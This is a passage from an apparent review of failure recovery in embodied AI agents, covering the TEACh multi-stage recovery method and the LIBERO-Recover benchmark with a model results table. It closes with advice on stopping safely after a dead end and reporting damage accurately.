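*Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery* also works forward from the current state. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, tested it on TEACh, a set of simulated household tasks in which the agent works out what to do from a conversation between two people. A language model writes a plan, and when a step fails, it goes through up to three stages:

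1. **Importance:** Does the task need this step? If the agent fails to clean a mug that is already clean, it can skip the step.
2. **Preconditions:** Does something have to happen first? An agent with a full hand may need to put an object down before it picks up another.
3. **Workaround:** Can another step achieve the same purpose, such as using a different knife?

A fourth stage follows if the agent reaches the end of the plan but hasn't completed the task. The model compares the scene with the task and adds whatever is missing.

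With GPT-4o, success rose from 24.9 to 36.5 percent in familiar rooms and from 22.1 to 31.2 percent in unfamiliar rooms. The paper's abstract gives the improvement in familiar rooms as 11.5 percent, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative increase was 47 percent. All versions started with the same plans, so better initial planning can't explain the difference.

The precondition stage and the final stage contributed most. Removing either one alone reduced success in familiar rooms to 32.0 percent, and removing both reduced it to 26.0 percent, barely above the rate with no recovery. In 37 percent of the runs that succeeded only after the final stage, the agent had repeated steps from the original plan to repair finished work that had been undone, for example by putting an object back in its container.

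A robot would have less information for these repairs than the simulated agent, which was given the true properties and locations of the objects it had observed. The final stage also depends on a reliable test of whether the task is complete. Even with accurate information about the objects, most failed steps had physical or practical causes. The agent couldn't find the object in 41 percent of cases and was badly positioned in 32 percent, a problem that better reasoning about preconditions would do little to fix.

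Workarounds were the least useful stage. Removing them lowered success by only about one point, partly because TEACh requires particular objects. When the agent couldn't find lettuce for a salad, it proposed apples, and when it couldn't find a sink, it proposed cleaning with a dish sponge. A person might accept some substitutes, but the agent would have to ask which ones, since the goal doesn't specify them.

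### Correcting a movement and restoring the scene

The agents in these studies choose named actions, whereas vision-language-action models have to recover by moving the arm. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, collected 2,178 situations in which such models had gone wrong on simulated LIBERO tasks. The failures came from the models' own runs, and nobody moved objects to create them. A vision-language model found the point of failure in each video and assigned it to one of four levels of difficulty:

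- **Retry:** the scene is essentially unchanged, so the robot can attempt the same grasp again.
- **Adapt:** the object has moved a little but is still usable, so the robot needs a different movement.
- **Restore the object:** the robot has to repair the object's state before it continues, for example by recovering a bowl that a failed grasp has displaced.
- **Restore the surroundings:** something that wasn't part of the task now blocks it, and the robot has to clear the obstruction first.

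When the six models tested started from failure states, their success rates all fell by more than 50 percent. For the two models with detailed scores, the drop was between 60 and 86 percentage points, depending on the tasks. For instance, OpenVLA-OFT completed 98 percent of the LIBERO-Spatial tasks from the usual starting positions but 16 percent from the failure states.

The following table shows each model's recovery rate, averaged over the benchmark's four equally weighted task groups. The last two models use world models.

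| Model | Retry | Adapt | Restore the object | Restore the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| π0 | 47% | 24% | 14% | 4% |
| π0-FAST | 40% | 23% | 16% | 4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 30% | 26% | 15% | 1% |
| Wan2-Policy | 18% | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can correct a movement but struggle to restore the state that the task needs. The averages support this for the first four models, but in 8 of the 24 combinations of model and task group, the recovery rate was higher when the robot had to restore an object than when it had to adapt. The collapse in recovery is much clearer at the hardest level, where no model recovered from any failure on LIBERO-100, the group with the most varied tasks.

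The exact scores for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 may be unreliable. Seven of their sixteen published scores, including all four on LIBERO-100, are identical to the decimal, possibly because of a copying error.

A robot may fail to fix a mistake even when it has the skill to do so. For example, a robot that has knocked a box in front of a bowl may keep reaching for the bowl, although it could pick up the box if someone told it to. The instruction mentions only the bowl, and the demonstrations in its training probably never showed anyone moving the box.

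Training on recoveries helped only a little. Four people controlled the robot by hand to record 3,184 recoveries from 413 failures. Adding these recordings to the training data raised the average recovery rate (again with each group weighted equally) from 17.8 to 21.2 percent for GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0 to 25.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. Recovery also worked better when the models carried out 4 movements instead of 32 between observations.

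LIBERO-Recover contains, by definition, only failures from which some sequence of actions can still complete the task, so the low scores reflect the limits of these models rather than goals that had become unreachable.

### What is left after a dead end

Once the last plate has broken, the robot does best to stop trying. Liu and colleagues observed that models that cannot recover from failures tend to repeat a failed action, often with increasingly serious consequences. A robot that keeps reaching for a broken plate may also knock over the glass and undo a subgoal it had already met.

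Agents designed for rewinding may be bad at stopping. Ye and colleagues' instructions for Minesweeper and Sokoban state that the task is solvable and that the agent "must never give up". This makes sense in a puzzle where the agent can always go back, but a robot with the same instruction would keep working on a task it can no longer complete. The Verify-Backtrack Loop can mark a path as failed, but it then plans again from the goal below and has no operation for declaring that the whole task has failed.

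A robot that gives up on a task should still make its surroundings safe before it stops moving. For example, it should turn off the heat if a pan is on the stove, and put down any glass it is holding somewhere stable. An agent that judges every action by its contribution to the original goal may skip these steps, so a designer can make them a separate goal that takes over when the task ends early.

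The robot then has to report accurately what happened. A useful report would list the subgoals that hold, the damage, and anything the robot couldn't check. "Failed to lay the table" leaves out the four of five items that are in place, and "table laid except for the plate" leaves out the fragments on the floor.

When rewinding, both ScienceWorld methods remove the abandoned steps from the agent's active history. On a real robot, this could delete the only record of the broken plate, so the log of physical damage should be stored where rewinding cannot erase it.

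An accurate report can also let a person make the task possible again, for example by bringing a replacement plate. The robot can then place it and finish the task if the fork, knife, glass and napkin are still where the robot left them.
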